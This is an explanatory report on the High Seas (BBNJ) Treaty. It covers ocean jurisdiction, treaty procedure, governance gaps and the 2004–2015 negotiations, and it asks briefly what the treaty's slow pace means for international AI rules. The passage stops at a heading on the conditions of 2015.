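# The High Seas Biodiversity Treaty: Two Decades from Legal Gap to Law, and What Its Pace Implies for AI Governance

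## How the law divides the ocean and how a treaty is made

The Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction (BBNJ) Agreement, or High Seas Treaty, is a United Nations treaty on marine life in the parts of the ocean that no state controls. In 2004 the UN General Assembly created a working group on the subject because no institution had the power to protect marine life there as a whole. Governments adopted the treaty on 19 June 2023. It entered into force on 17 January 2026, meaning that it began to bind the states that had joined it (IISD, *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*, 2026). Pabreja and Huhn (London School of Economics, 2026) counted 89 parties as of May 2026 and expected their first conference around January 2027.

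The high seas treaty took a little over 21 years to go from first study to binding law. Some governments and researchers now want international rules for advanced artificial intelligence, whose abilities change markedly from year to year. If an AI agreement took close to two decades, it would govern technology its drafters had never seen. Whether the high seas timetable is a fair guide depends on why the treaty took so long, and understanding that requires some background in the law of the sea and the law of treaties.

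### The zones of the sea

Most of the ocean's legal boundaries come from UNCLOS, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A coastal state measures its zones outward from a baseline, normally the low-water line, in nautical miles of about 1.85 kilometres. The United Nations pamphlet *UNCLOS at 30* (2012) gives the distances. In the territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles out, the state is sovereign much as it is on land, although foreign ships may pass through peacefully. In the next belt, up to 24 miles out, it may enforce its customs and immigration laws. In the exclusive economic zone, which can extend to 200 miles, the state controls the fish, oil and wind energy, but it does not own the water, and ships of all nations may cross it.

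The seabed has its own boundary. A coastal state has exclusive rights to the minerals of its continental shelf, and to the animals that live fixed to it, out to 200 miles. Where the submerged edge of the continent extends farther, the rights do too, generally up to 350 miles or an alternative limit based on water depth. A commission of 21 scientists reviews each claim to seabed beyond 200 miles.

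The high seas are the waters outside the national zones. UNCLOS uses the term "the Area" for the seabed beyond the continental shelves. Article 1 of the BBNJ Agreement (United Nations, 2023) defines "areas beyond national jurisdiction" as the high seas and the Area.

The legal boundaries in the water and on the seabed do not always coincide. Where a country's continental shelf runs past 200 miles, the high seas lie above seabed that belongs, for most practical purposes, to that country. The country has the rights to a clam on the bottom there, but anyone may catch a fish swimming a metre above it. Any scheme to protect that spot as a single ecosystem has to deal with both legal regimes.

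*Four Treaties in One* (Bodansky 2024), an American law professor's account of the BBNJ Agreement, puts the areas beyond national jurisdiction at roughly half the Earth's surface, two-thirds of the ocean's surface and 95 per cent of its volume. The volume figure is common in writing on the subject but looks too high. It would give national waters, the other third of the ocean's surface, an average depth of little more than 500 metres, yet many exclusive economic zones, especially around oceanic islands, lie over water several kilometres deep. On any estimate, the areas beyond national jurisdiction contain most of the planet's living space. By Bodansky's figures, people have explored only 5 to 20 per cent of the ocean.

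### Why the rules follow the flag

On land, a state's laws apply to anyone in its territory. Article 89 of UNCLOS bars states from claiming sovereignty over any part of the high seas (FCDO, 1999). Instead, each ship there sails under the flag of one state, and with few exceptions only that state, the flag state, has jurisdiction over it.

After a collision on the high seas, only the flag state may order the ship's arrest, even for an investigation. A foreign warship may board a merchant vessel only on reasonable suspicion of piracy, slave trading, unauthorised broadcasting, sailing without a nationality, or hiding that it has the same nationality as the warship. Illegal fishing and pollution are not on this list, although states can grant one another wider powers by treaty. A government with clear grounds to believe that a flag state is not controlling its ship may report the facts to that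 state, which must then investigate and take action "if appropriate".

The system therefore depends on how well flag states control their ships. UNCLOS calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag, which is meant to prevent ships from registering in countries that have no real control over them. Warner (2014), in *Conserving marine biodiversity in areas beyond national jurisdiction*, found that in practice the link has often been missing and that unsafe ships keep operating as a result.

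A second limit comes from the law of treaties. A treaty binds only its parties, the states that have consented to it, unless its rules become custom that all states accept as law. Suppose that twenty states agree to close a patch of the high seas to bottom trawling. Each must keep trawlers flying its flag out of the area, but a trawler from a twenty-first state may keep fishing there, subject only to the general duty in UNCLOS to cooperate in conservation. Warner describes how such free riders weaken the incentive for vessels to accept restrictions set by regional fisheries bodies, the organisations through which their states manage fishing in one region. Owners may also change flags, which UNCLOS permits when the change of registry is real. Article 62 of the BBNJ Agreement requires parties to "encourage" outsiders to join and to adopt consistent laws, but parties cannot compel them.

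### Freedom of the high seas and common heritage

Two competing principles govern who may use what lies beyond national waters. The much older one is freedom of the high seas. According to the United Nations (1998), from the seventeenth century states held a narrow belt of sea along their coasts, and the rest was "free to all and belonging to none". Article 87 of UNCLOS preserves this principle by allowing every state, including landlocked ones, to sail, fly over, fish, do research, lay cables and pipelines, and build installations on the high seas. In doing so, states must pay due regard to other states' interests, protect the marine environment and cooperate in conserving fish. But nobody needs permission to start these activities, and fish belong to whoever catches them.

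The principle of the common heritage of humankind dates from the 1960s, when mining companies and governments became interested in the metal-rich nodules on the deep seabed. On 1 November 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, warned the General Assembly of a scramble for the ocean floor and called for an international regime to govern it. The Assembly later declared the resources of the deep seabed to be the common heritage of mankind, and UNCLOS made the principle law. Under the articles collected in the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*, no state or company may appropriate any part of the Area. The rights to its resources belong to mankind as a whole. The International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf and must provide for the profits to be shared equitably.

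The two principles differ on what a country with the ships and money to reach a resource owes to countries without them. Under freedom of the high seas it owes them restraint and consideration, and under common heritage it needs authorisation and must share the proceeds. Poorer states have therefore generally favoured common heritage for valuable deep-sea resources, while states with research fleets and biotechnology firms have stressed freedom.

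UNCLOS limits conflict between the two principles by sorting resources between them, but the sorting is incomplete. It defines the "resources" of the Area as minerals, so a nodule on the deep seabed is common heritage, but the definition does not cover a bacterium living on that nodule, even if its genes might one day yield a medicine. According to Bodansky, developing states argued that such genetic material should also be common heritage, while developed states held that freedom of research allows whoever collects it to use it as they wish. The negotiators of the BBNJ Agreement eventually put both principles in Article 7 without ranking them.

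The common heritage principle had already reduced support for UNCLOS. Industrialised states, including the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom, objected to the original rules for seabed mining. According to the International Seabed Authority (2002), a further agreement in 1994 settled the outstanding differences by making significant changes to those rules. UNCLOS took nine years to negotiate and twelve more to enter into force. The objections help explain why the convention reached sixty parties without the industrialised states whose companies were most likely to mine, but they do not explain all of the twelve-year delay, since Guyana became the sixtieth state to join in 1993, before the rules changed.

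### From mandate to first conference

A treaty made through the UN passes through a fairly standard series of steps, and the BBNJ Agreement went through all of them.

| Step | What happens | BBNJ Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The General Assembly opens talks and sets their subject | 2015 for preparatory talks, 2017 for the treaty conference |
| Negotiation | States bargain over the text | 2016–2023, including the preparatory talks |
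| Adoption | The conference fixes the final wording | 19 June 2023 |
| Signature | States declare that they support the treaty and mean to consider joining | 20 September 2023 to 20 September 2025 |
| Ratification | Each state consents to be bound, by its own national procedure | 60th in September 2025 |
| Entry into force | The treaty starts to bind its parties | 17 January 2026 |
| First Conference of the Parties (COP) | The parties meet to set rules and create the treaty's working bodies | Due around January 2027 |

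A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign a treaty, as can anyone with a written authorisation known as full powers (Commonwealth Secretariat, 2025). A state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose (United Nations, 2024), but the treaty's obligations do not apply to it until it ratifies, accepts or approves the treaty, all of which have the same effect. In many countries ratification requires a vote in parliament and sometimes new legislation. A state that missed the signing period can still accede, which combines signature and ratification in one step.

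Negotiators also choose how many ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force. A low number lets it take effect sooner, but with fewer states bound by it. For the BBNJ Agreement they chose 60, the same number as for UNCLOS, followed by a wait of 120 days. The European Union's own ratification does not count in addition to those of its member states. UN Geneva's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025) reports that Morocco and Sierra Leone brought the total to 61 on the same Friday. Article 69 allows provisional application, under which a government announces that it will follow the treaty before the treaty binds it. Article 70 forbids reservations, which would let a state opt out of parts of the treaty, except where another article expressly allows them.

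How much a single unwilling state can hold up a treaty depends on the step in the process and on what consensus means. In UN practice, a decision by consensus is one to which no state formally objects, whereas unanimity requires every state to vote in favour. Governments that dislike a text often let it through under consensus by keeping quiet. International law does not require consensus to adopt a treaty. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the ordinary rule at an international conference is a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, though a conference may choose a different rule.

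A determined majority could therefore outvote the objector, but it usually tries not to because, under the law of the flag, the new rules would not bind the objector's ships if it declined to join. If that state has a large fishing fleet, its absence would defeat much of the treaty's purpose. A state with many ships therefore has far more bargaining power than its single vote suggests, while a landlocked state with no fleet gains little by threatening to stay out.

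The effect is greatest before a draft exists. The General Assembly can open negotiations by majority vote, but it gains little from a treaty conference that the main users of the high seas reject. A working group agreed in 2011 on the subjects that a high-seas agreement should cover. Bodansky writes that the United States, Canada, Japan, Iceland and Russia were among the countries that still thought existing agreements were sufficient, and the Assembly did not start preparatory talks until 2015. When the treaty conference opened in 2018, its president, Rena Lee of Singapore, had no authority to write a draft. She received it only after the second session, so delegates spent two sessions stating their views without a negotiating text.

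During the bargaining, an objector can refuse one clause until it gets its way on another. In the final hours it can also threaten to block the whole text, since no delegation wants to go home with nothing after years of work. The conference adopted the BBNJ Agreement by consensus. *The high seas biodiversity treaty*, a commentary from the French policy institute IDDRI, says this is widely regarded as a victory for multilateral diplomacy.

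After adoption, a lone objector loses most of its power. It can refuse to sign or ratify, but the treaty can enter into force with ratifications from any sixty other states. Delay at this stage comes mostly from parliaments with full calendars and ministries short of lawyers. If the negotiators had required ratification by particular states, each of those states would have kept a veto.

Some of that power returns at the first COP, where Article 47 requires the parties to adopt their rules of procedure and financial rules by consensus, so one party can hold them up. The rules of the old treaty conference apply in the meantime, which limits the damage. On most questions of substance, the parties must try for consensus, but if that fails they may decide by a two-thirds majority, or three-quarters for the budget. Pabreja and Huhn regard this voting rule as a safeguard against a few countries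 blocking progress, a recurring problem in bodies that can act only by consensus. The rule is an improvement over such bodies, but it applies only to states that have joined, and a party that loses too many votes can leave with a year's notice.

Changing the treaty later is even slower. The next COP can discuss a proposed amendment only if at least half the parties support doing so. If the COP adopts the amendment, the parties must ratify it much as they ratified the original treaty. It takes effect only when two-thirds have done so, and only for the parties that have ratified it. Changes to the technical annexes are quicker. They apply to every party 180 days after the meeting that adopts them, except those that object in writing within that time.

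## How high-seas biodiversity was left without a responsible body, 1982–2003

UNCLOS, adopted in 1982, covers the whole ocean, and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity covers all forms of life, but neither put any institution in charge of marine life beyond national waters. This left a governance gap, meaning a risk or activity that no institution has both the mandate and the power to regulate as a whole.

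### Where the two conventions stop

Article 192 of UNCLOS obliges every state to protect and preserve the marine environment everywhere. Article 194 adds a duty to protect rare or fragile ecosystems, and Articles 204 to 206 require states to monitor and assess the effects of activities under their control. But UNCLOS left each state to carry out these duties itself. It created an authority to manage only one use of the ocean beyond national waters, seabed mining, because Article 133 of the United Nations' *Part XI The Area* defines the Area's "resources" as minerals alone. Article 145 requires that body, the International Seabed Authority, to protect the plants and animals of the deep seabed, but only from harm caused by mining.

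The limit to minerals reflects what the negotiators knew when they worked out the seabed rules in the early 1970s. The general view then was that the deep ocean floor was a desert scattered with metal nodules. Scientists discovered hydrothermal vents, hot springs on the seabed that support dense communities of life without sunlight, in 1977, and the vents' possible commercial value became clear only some years later. In a study of the two conventions, the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity (2003) suggested that the negotiators might have included living resources had they known more. That may be too hopeful, since industrialised states already objected to the mineral rules and a shared claim to genes would have given them another reason to stay out.

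The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity has a different limit. Under Article 4 (*Jurisdictional Scope*), it applies to the components of biodiversity, such as species and their genes, only within a party's national limits, but it applies to "processes and activities" under a party's control anywhere. A government whose company dredges the high-seas floor must therefore attend to the effects of the dredging, but it has no duty to look after the species living there. Beyond national waters, Article 5 calls only for cooperation between the parties. Under Article 22, they must also apply the convention consistently with the law of the sea, so it could not override the freedoms in UNCLOS.

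This limit follows from the convention's central bargain, in which each state controls the genetic resources in its territory and can ask for a share of the benefits in return for access. No state can grant or refuse access on the high seas.

### Organisations with one job each

The remaining work fell to bodies that each managed one activity or one region. Greiber lists the main ones in *Existing Regulatory, Institutional and General Governance Gaps*, a briefing for the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN).

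| Body | What it regulates beyond national waters | Where its power ended |
|---|---|---|
| International Seabed Authority | Mining in the Area | Harm to seabed life from anything except mining |
| Regional fisheries bodies | Fishing in one region or for one group of species | Regions with no such body, ships of non-members, and much of the life that fishers do not target |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency | Pollution from ships and dumping of waste | Underwater noise, and enforcement, which is up to states |
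| Regional seas conventions | The marine environment of one region | The edge of national waters, in all but four cases |

The four exceptions cover Antarctica, the North-East Atlantic, the Mediterranean and pockets of high seas in the South Pacific.

The fisheries bodies mattered most, because fishing was the most widely recognised threat to high-seas life. Warner, in *Conserving marine biodiversity in areas beyond national jurisdiction*, found that they covered tuna in nearly every ocean but left large gaps in coverage of other fish. Until the end of 2009 the Pacific had no general commission for species that do not migrate long distances. Many of the older bodies also let members opt out of agreed measures, and their rules for non-target species were often voluntary. The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement, made under UNCLOS, introduced more cautious management. It applies to stocks that migrate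 long distances or straddle the edge of national waters, and does not specifically cover fish that spend their whole lives on the high seas.

### One vent field, five questions

In December 2000 a research cruise discovered Lost City, a vent field about 800 metres down on the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, wholly beyond national jurisdiction. *Overlapping and fragmentation in the protection and conservation of the marine environment* (Ardito, Andreone and Rovere, 2023) describes carbonate chimneys 60 metres high that release warm fluid rich in hydrogen and methane. The vents have sustained dense communities of microbes for at least 40,000 years. A government that wanted to protect the site in 2003 would have had to ask a different body about each threat.

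Deep-water trawls can reach 800 metres. The Lost City hydrothermal field lies at about 30 degrees north, south of the waters where the two North Atlantic fisheries bodies regulate bottom fishing. An Atlantic commission managed tuna there, but other fish came only under regional committees of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. In 2008, *Regulatory and Governance Gaps in the International Regime*, by Gjerde, Dotinga and colleagues, found that these committees could still only advise, not make binding rules. That left the trawler's flag state as the only authority that could regulate its bottom fishing there.

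**Mining.** The Seabed Authority had real power over mining, since nobody may mine the Area without a contract from it. But it did not have to follow other institutions' findings about the site, and it gave one of them little weight. In 2014 the parties to the biodiversity convention recognised Lost City as an ecologically or biologically significant area, a scientific label that creates no legal obligation. In August 2017 the Authority's council nonetheless approved a Polish application to explore for metal sulphides over an area that includes the vents, and a 15-year contract began in February 2018. According to Ardito and colleagues, neither the council nor its expert commission acknowledged the 2014 listing. The commission noted only that no protected area had officially been designated in the contract zone. The contract covers exploration, not commercial mining, and the Authority could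 still refuse permission to extract anything.

IMO conventions limit what ships may discharge, and they apply on the high seas to ships of the states that have accepted them. Shipping is probably the smallest threat to the field, which lies 800 metres down, but some discharge limits depend on distance from land and so give no protection in mid-ocean. A port state may prosecute a visiting ship for an illegal discharge on the high seas, but it does not have to.

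The law was least clear on sampling microbes. UNCLOS leaves all states free to do scientific research in the Area without a permit, provided that the work is peaceful, benefits mankind and leads to published results. It does not mention bioprospecting, the search for genes or chemicals with commercial value. A company doing such work would normally keep its results to itself. The Seabed Authority could not regulate sampling because microbes are not minerals, and the Convention on Biological Diversity covered only expeditions under its parties' control. The convention secretariat's *Bioprospecting of Genetic Resources of the Deep Sea-Bed* (1996) concluded that the most plausible reading of the law was open access, meaning that whoever collected the organisms could keep them.

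A rule that depended on the purpose of an expedition would have been hard to apply anyway, because a cruise that set out as research could become prospecting after it returned. The 2003 study mentions American academics studying deep-seabed communities under contract to a biotechnology company that cloned and sold enzymes from organisms in extreme environments. The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity also found it odd that the law should protect vent life from miners but not from the scientists and companies collecting it.

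No institution could regulate the combined effect of fishing and mining on a site. At many vents, though not at Lost City, whose chimneys are carbonate, the organisms live on energy from the same sulphides that miners want, so any decision about mining also affects the organisms. A fisheries body could count trawl tows and the Seabed Authority could review a mining plan, but neither could add up the total damage and set a limit for the site. Bodansky lists the lack of any mechanism for cumulative impacts among the gaps that the BBNJ Agreement was meant to fill.

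Lost City's location makes it an unfavourable case. A vent field farther north, between Iceland and the Azores, would have been covered by both a fisheries body and a regional environmental convention, although neither could control mining.

### From a legal puzzle to a UN agenda item

The genetic side of the problem drew attention first. *The deepest of ironies*, by the environmental lawyer Glowka (1995), examined genetic resources and scientific research on the international seabed. IUCN issued the paper for the first meeting of the biodiversity convention's scientific advisers, in Paris in September 1995, and a version appeared as an article in 1996. Glowka reported that scientists had by then visited only about 100 vent systems and had taken biological samples from very few.

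Two months after the Paris meeting, the parties to the biodiversity convention asked their secretariat to study the question with the UN's law of the sea office. In 1996 the UN Secretary-General urged states that belonged to both conventions to coordinate and to consider whether they needed new rules. The secretariat's preliminary note that July described deep-sea genetic resources as effectively unregulated "by accident rather than design". It set out four options: leave the resources open to all, bring them under the Seabed Authority, bring them under the biodiversity convention, or create a new regime.

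The Convention on Biological Diversity secretariat saw a case for acting early. It reasoned that governments could base rules on fairness before companies had invested, whereas later rules would tend to protect existing investors. It thought a regime might even come together "relatively quickly by international standards", because nobody yet owned the resources or had a large commercial interest in them, and it warned that these conditions would not last. It also gave reasons to wait. Governments had spent enormous effort on rules for a seabed mining industry that had not appeared, and a heavy bureaucracy might prevent a biotechnology industry from developing.

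The full study appeared in February 2003, more than seven years after the parties had asked for it. It found a "lacuna" in the law on commercial use of deep-seabed genes. One of its suggestions was that the parties to UNCLOS could, without amending the treaty, adopt an agreed interpretation under which the "resources" of the Area included living ones. They never did so. The suggestion probably had little chance because it would have settled the dispute between common heritage and freedom of the high seas at once.

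Meanwhile, a second concern, damage to habitats, was getting more attention in New York. Each year the General Assembly prepares for its oceans debate with an open meeting called the Informal Consultative Process. In April 2002 its participants proposed that international organisations urgently examine the risks to life on seamounts, the underwater mountains where many deep-water fish gather. The Assembly took up the proposal and made vulnerable marine ecosystems a topic for the 2003 meeting. Participants discussed seabed biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction at the 2004 meeting, and that November the Assembly created its working group.

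Developing countries cared most about who would profit from genes, while conservationists cared most about trawling and protected areas. The working group took up both concerns.

The 21 years usually given for the high seas treaty are counted from this 2004 decision. The treaty entered into force a little over 30 years after Glowka's paper, and for the first nine of those years no forum was responsible for dealing with the problem as a whole.

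### Four different failures

IUCN published the most systematic inventory of the gaps in 2008, in time for the working group's second meeting. Gjerde and colleagues reviewed the treaties by activity and by ocean. They called missing or inadequate rules "regulatory gaps" and missing or mismatched institutions "governance gaps". This report uses the second term more broadly. The two kinds of gap often overlap, since an area with no regional fisheries body lacks both a regulator and rules. The findings are easier to weigh when sorted by what it would take to fix each gap.

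No specific rule covered bioprospecting, ocean fertilisation, or laying cables and building installations on the high seas. In ocean fertilisation, a ship adds iron to seawater to stimulate plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. Specific provisions required an environmental impact assessment, a study of a project's likely harm before it starts, only for mining, dumping and some fishing. Filling these gaps required new law.

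In other cases a rule existed but nobody could enforce it. UNCLOS already forbade states to let their ships wreck fragile ecosystems, but no body reviewed flag states' performance, and it was unclear whether any state could sue on behalf of the international community. A government that objected to the destruction of a vent field in the Area might have struggled to get a court to hear its case, because the damage was not to its own property. Fixing this required a court or a compliance body more than another legal duty.

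Poor coordination was a separate problem, and adding treaties could make it worse. Mahon, Fanning and colleagues (2016), in *Governance*, identified 100 international arrangements relevant to areas beyond national jurisdiction. Of these, 25 touched on biodiversity and six dealt with it alone, some of them covering a single group of animals such as polar bears or seals. UN-Oceans, which was meant to connect the UN's ocean agencies, had no staff or resources to do so. The researchers scored each arrangement from 0 to 3 on how it takes and carries out decisions, and most scored 1 for decision-making because their decisions were only recommendations. These scores measure rules on paper, not what governments did. Kristina Gjerde was a lead author of both this study and the IUCN analysis, so the study is not fully independent support for that analysis.

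Finally, many states had not joined the agreements and bodies that did exist. In 2008 the Fish Stocks Agreement had 67 parties, not including China, South Korea or most of Latin America. Some fishing states deliberately stayed out of regional bodies. Others tried to join but were offered less than full membership or an unfair share of the catch, so not all outsiders were free riders by choice. The United States, which had one of the largest deep-sea research fleets, had joined neither UNCLOS nor the biodiversity convention. New law does little to solve this problem unless these states accept it.

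The IUCN inventory was part of a case for change. The German and Dutch governments helped pay for it, and a companion paper outlined a possible new agreement under UNCLOS. However, readers can check most of the inventory's entries against the treaties themselves, and it lists no major gaps for the Antarctic or the Mediterranean.

### The argument that the law was already complete

Opponents of a new treaty could argue that UNCLOS had left no gap. In 1999 the General Assembly recalled that the convention sets the legal framework for all activities in the oceans. Even the 2003 study, which found a legal gap, accepted that UNCLOS covers work on deep-seabed genes and that its general rules on living resources apply to them. On this reading, the law had always covered Lost City. Every state already had to keep its trawlers and sampling teams from ruining a fragile ecosystem and to cooperate in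 conserving high-seas life. By this argument, the problem was that governments were not doing what they had promised.

There was evidence for this view. In 2002 the fisheries body for the North-East Atlantic used its existing powers to close part of the Reykjanes Ridge, south-west of Iceland, to bottom fishing. The favourable assessments of the Antarctic and the Mediterranean suggested that regional institutions could protect biodiversity where states wanted them to. Some states outside UNCLOS were also joining it without a new treaty. It had 141 parties in January 2003, and the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI* (2025) gives the total as 169 states plus the European Union.

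Greiber replied that better implementation could not be enough, because the general duties came with no common procedures or standards. This argument is weaker for fishing, since full compliance with UNCLOS would have protected a vent field from trawlers, and a new treaty could not make a reluctant flag state police its fleet. It is stronger for genetic resources, because UNCLOS requires research in the Area to benefit mankind but does not specify what a company that sells an enzyme from a vent microbe owes to anyone else. Full compliance would also fail to prevent combined effects, since each state could assess its own ships in good faith and find their impact small while the total impact destroyed the site.

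## The dispute over whether a new treaty was needed, 2004–2015

On 17 November 2004 the UN General Assembly created the Working Group to study marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction. It asked the group to survey existing activities, examine the scientific, legal and economic questions, and suggest ways for states to cooperate. The mandate did not allow the group to make recommendations to the Assembly, according to *A long and winding road* (Druel, Rochette and colleagues, 2013), a history of the talks. The group gained that power for its third meeting, in 2010, but could recommend only what every state present would accept.

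The group also met rarely. It first met in February 2006, fifteen months after the Assembly's decision, and then in 2008 and 2010. In total, it held nine meetings over 41 scheduled days, or about eight working weeks, so much of the delay was time between meetings. More frequent meetings might not have helped much, though, because several of the largest users of the high seas did not think a treaty was necessary.

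The disagreement was clear from the first meeting, where Austria, speaking for the European Union, proposed a new agreement under UNCLOS. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Meeting of the BBNJ Working Group* (2006), a summary by a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks, records the replies. Delegates distinguished an "implementation gap", meaning that states were not carrying out existing rules, from a governance gap that only new rules could fill. The EU thought both existed and that states should address them together. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Norway and Iceland argued that full use of existing agreements would deal with the most pressing threats.

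### The case for each position

The EU's case for a treaty came largely from its members' difficulties in regional bodies. As members of OSPAR, the environmental commission for the North-East Atlantic, and of the Antarctic fisheries and conservation commission, they were trying to create protected areas through both. The rules for these areas did not bind non-members, and other bodies still controlled some of the activities inside them. From 2008 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity had scientific criteria for identifying important sites, but no global forum could protect the sites they identified. The EU wanted a treaty that would create such a forum and give regional protected areas worldwide recognition.

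Australia and New Zealand also wanted more conservation, though in 2006 they asked for time to consider the EU's proposal. Developing countries were less interested. The proposal covered protected areas and cooperation between existing bodies but left out genetic resources, impact assessment and technology transfer.

Most developing countries negotiated together as the Group of 77 and China, or G77. They based their claim that deep-seabed genes were common heritage on the General Assembly's 1970 declaration, which did not define the "resources" of the Area and so, on their reading, included living ones. UNCLOS defines these resources as minerals, contrary to the G77's reading, but its preamble says that its parties wish to develop the principles of the 1970 declaration. The G77 also regarded common heritage as customary law, which would bind states that had never joined UNCLOS.

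The fairness argument was stronger than the legal one. According to figures that Druel and colleagues cite, ten countries held 90 per cent of the patents associated with genes of marine origin, so open access favoured a small group. But the figure covers marine genes in general and is weak evidence of how much came from beyond national waters. New Zealand complained in 2011 that patents often gave incomplete information about where the genes came from.

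The common heritage argument also had a gap, because the 1970 declaration covers only the seabed and would be difficult to apply to a microbe drifting in the water above a vent. Some developing countries wanted the Seabed Authority to manage genetic resources, but states outside UNCLOS cannot be members of the Authority, and its council has seats reserved for large mineral exporters and investors in mining. Druel and colleagues thought the Authority would need new or reorganised bodies to do the job.

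The United States, Canada, Japan, Iceland and Russia opposed a new agreement. One argument was that negotiating it would be slow and uncertain, whereas states could improve fisheries management immediately. This was a serious point in 2006, because delegates then broadly agreed that illegal and destructive fishing were the most urgent threats. Canada argued that regional bodies knew their own waters and could best choose how to protect them. The United States held that the freedom of the high seas covered genetic resources and that controlling access to them would hold back research. It also held that UNCLOS's research provisions covered pure research but not commercial prospecting.

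By 2015 opponents had also argued that a burdensome new institution might drive away the states with the most ships and laboratories, a risk that worried supporters too.

The sceptics also had interests to protect. The United States held the most patents on marine genes and Japan the third most, and Japan belonged to almost all the regional fisheries bodies. That does not make the sceptics' arguments wrong, but their conduct in the regional bodies is a fair test of their claim that those bodies were enough. Druel and colleagues report that Russia was among the states that blocked proposed protected areas in the Southern Ocean in 2012 and 2013. Norway and Iceland resisted some proposals in the North-East Atlantic, mainly where these lay above seabed that they claimed. The United States has a better record, since it supported protection in the Southern Ocean and the Sargasso Sea. Regional bodies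 could protect the high seas when their members agreed, but some of the governments that recommended these bodies in New York were preventing agreement within them.

### How the package deal came together

For five years the group made little progress on the main question. At the 2008 meeting, states agreed only that they differed on whether any gap existed, according to IISD's *Working Group Considers Measures to Protect Marine Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction*.

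The EU changed its position first. By 2008 it had realised it could not win wide support without an offer on genetic resources. It suggested a shared system for access to samples and benefits, modelled on an existing treaty for crop genes, and in 2010 it proposed including benefit-sharing in the new agreement. This was a concession because Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands, all then EU members, were among the ten leading patent holders. The EU still rejected the common heritage principle for genes.

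In October 2010 the parties to the biodiversity convention adopted the Nagoya Protocol, which sets rules for sharing the benefits of genetic resources found within countries. Delegates to the Working Group had thought it premature to discuss high-seas genes before the Nagoya negotiations ended, and the protocol's adoption removed that reason for waiting. It also showed that states could agree to share benefits without first declaring the resources common heritage, so the G77 could more easily bargain over sharing without giving up its legal position.

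At the June 2011 meeting, the EU, the G77 and Mexico proposed a package deal in which states would negotiate four subjects together: genetic resources, including benefit-sharing; protected areas and similar tools; environmental impact assessment; and capacity-building with the transfer of marine technology. Bodansky calls this strategy "combine and conquer", and political scientists call it issue linkage. Each side accepts terms it cares less about, or even dislikes, in return for terms it wants. States had used the same method to negotiate UNCLOS.

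Neither half of the package had enough support to succeed alone. The EU and its allies wanted conservation but lacked the votes, and developing countries had little reason to accept limits on future uses of the high seas without gaining anything on genetic resources. The G77 wanted benefit-sharing and had enough members to win a simple majority in the General Assembly, but a vote could not make companies in countries outside the treaty share their profits. A benefit-sharing treaty needed at least some of the states that held the patents, and the EU could bring in several of them.

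Splitting the subjects into separate treaties would not have removed the opposition either, because each treaty would probably have faced a different group of powerful opponents. The United States was more open to conservation measures than to benefit-sharing, while Iceland came to accept that the law had a gap on genetic resources but wanted fisheries left alone.

In 2011 the sceptics did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *4th Meeting of the BBNJ Working Group* (2011) reports that delegates spent the last day debating a few words. The EU, the G77 and Mexico had already dropped their demand for a negotiating conference and asked only for a reference to the "possible development" of an implementing agreement, which would put UNCLOS into effect as the 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement does. The United States, which had not joined UNCLOS, preferred an agreement "building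 on the framework established by UNCLOS". Canada and Iceland questioned the phrase "single undertaking", which the G77 explained as progress on all the subjects together.

The compromise referred to the "possible development of a multilateral agreement under UNCLOS" and said that states would address the four subjects "together and as a whole". It also kept better implementation of existing agreements as an option. Supporters thus secured an agenda for a treaty, although the sceptics had not yet accepted that there should be one.

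### What linkage cost

The first drawback of the compromise was the loss of interim measures. Before 2011 the EU had proposed a General Assembly resolution on impact assessment, pilot protected areas, a standard agreement for cooperation between regional bodies, and joint research cruises with scientists from developing countries. Druel and colleagues found that these proposals all disappeared from EU statements after the compromise. The G77 opposed short-term measures until states had settled the legal regime, because the EU might lose interest in benefit-sharing once it had its conservation measures. Holding back the easier measures kept both sides committed, but it also prevented the most willing states from acting first through the Working Group.

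How much this mattered in practice is uncertain. Some of the measures had already failed to win consensus in 2010, before the package existed, so the EU may have given up proposals that would never have passed. States could still act in other forums, and some did.

The second drawback was complexity. Because the subjects had to advance together, a dispute over patents could delay discussion of protected areas. Negotiators later had to write what Bodansky describes as four treaties in one, each with its own aims and obligations, which took twelve years after the 2011 deal. He argues that agreement was possible only because states combined the subjects. The record up to 2011 supports him, since the EU's conservation proposal had made no progress for five years, but nobody tried a narrower deal, such as impact assessment in return for research training.

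The effect on pace was immediate. In May 2012 delegates argued over the order of the agenda and the terms of two workshops, and they left without a plan for negotiations. One negotiator told Earth Negotiations Bulletin that the group could have drafted those terms a year earlier. Argentina complained that the states blocking progress in the Working Group had argued in another UN negotiation the week before that the subject should stay with the Working Group.

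### A deadline from Rio

The other negotiation was for the UN Conference on Sustainable Development, known as Rio+20, held in Rio de Janeiro in June 2012. Supporters of a new treaty hoped that heads of government would settle the dispute their diplomats could not. The 1992 Rio summit had set a precedent by calling for the conference that produced the Fish Stocks Agreement. The first draft of the Rio+20 declaration, in January 2012, committed states to open negotiations "as soon as possible".

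The United States, Russia and Venezuela were among those that refused. Venezuela, which was not a party to UNCLOS, objected for a different reason from the other two: it did not want a new agreement to draw it into the convention's obligations. The final declaration committed states to address the problem urgently and, instead of opening negotiations, to take a decision on developing an international instrument before the end of the General Assembly's 69th session, in 2015.

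States had promised only to decide whether to develop a treaty, but the deadline changed the Working Group's task. Opponents could no longer simply ask for another year of study, because the Assembly would have to decide yes or no by then. After two workshops in May 2013, the Working Group met in August, borrowed a method from the preparations for the Arms Trade Treaty, and scheduled at least three more sessions on the "scope, parameters and feasibility" of an agreement.

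Delegates first discussed detailed options for most of the package at the two 2014 sessions. Supporters of a new treaty could not yet answer some of the questions raised there. The United States, for example, asked whether a fish could count as a genetic resource, and who in the long chain from laboratory to shop would have to share the benefits.

### The conditions of 2015

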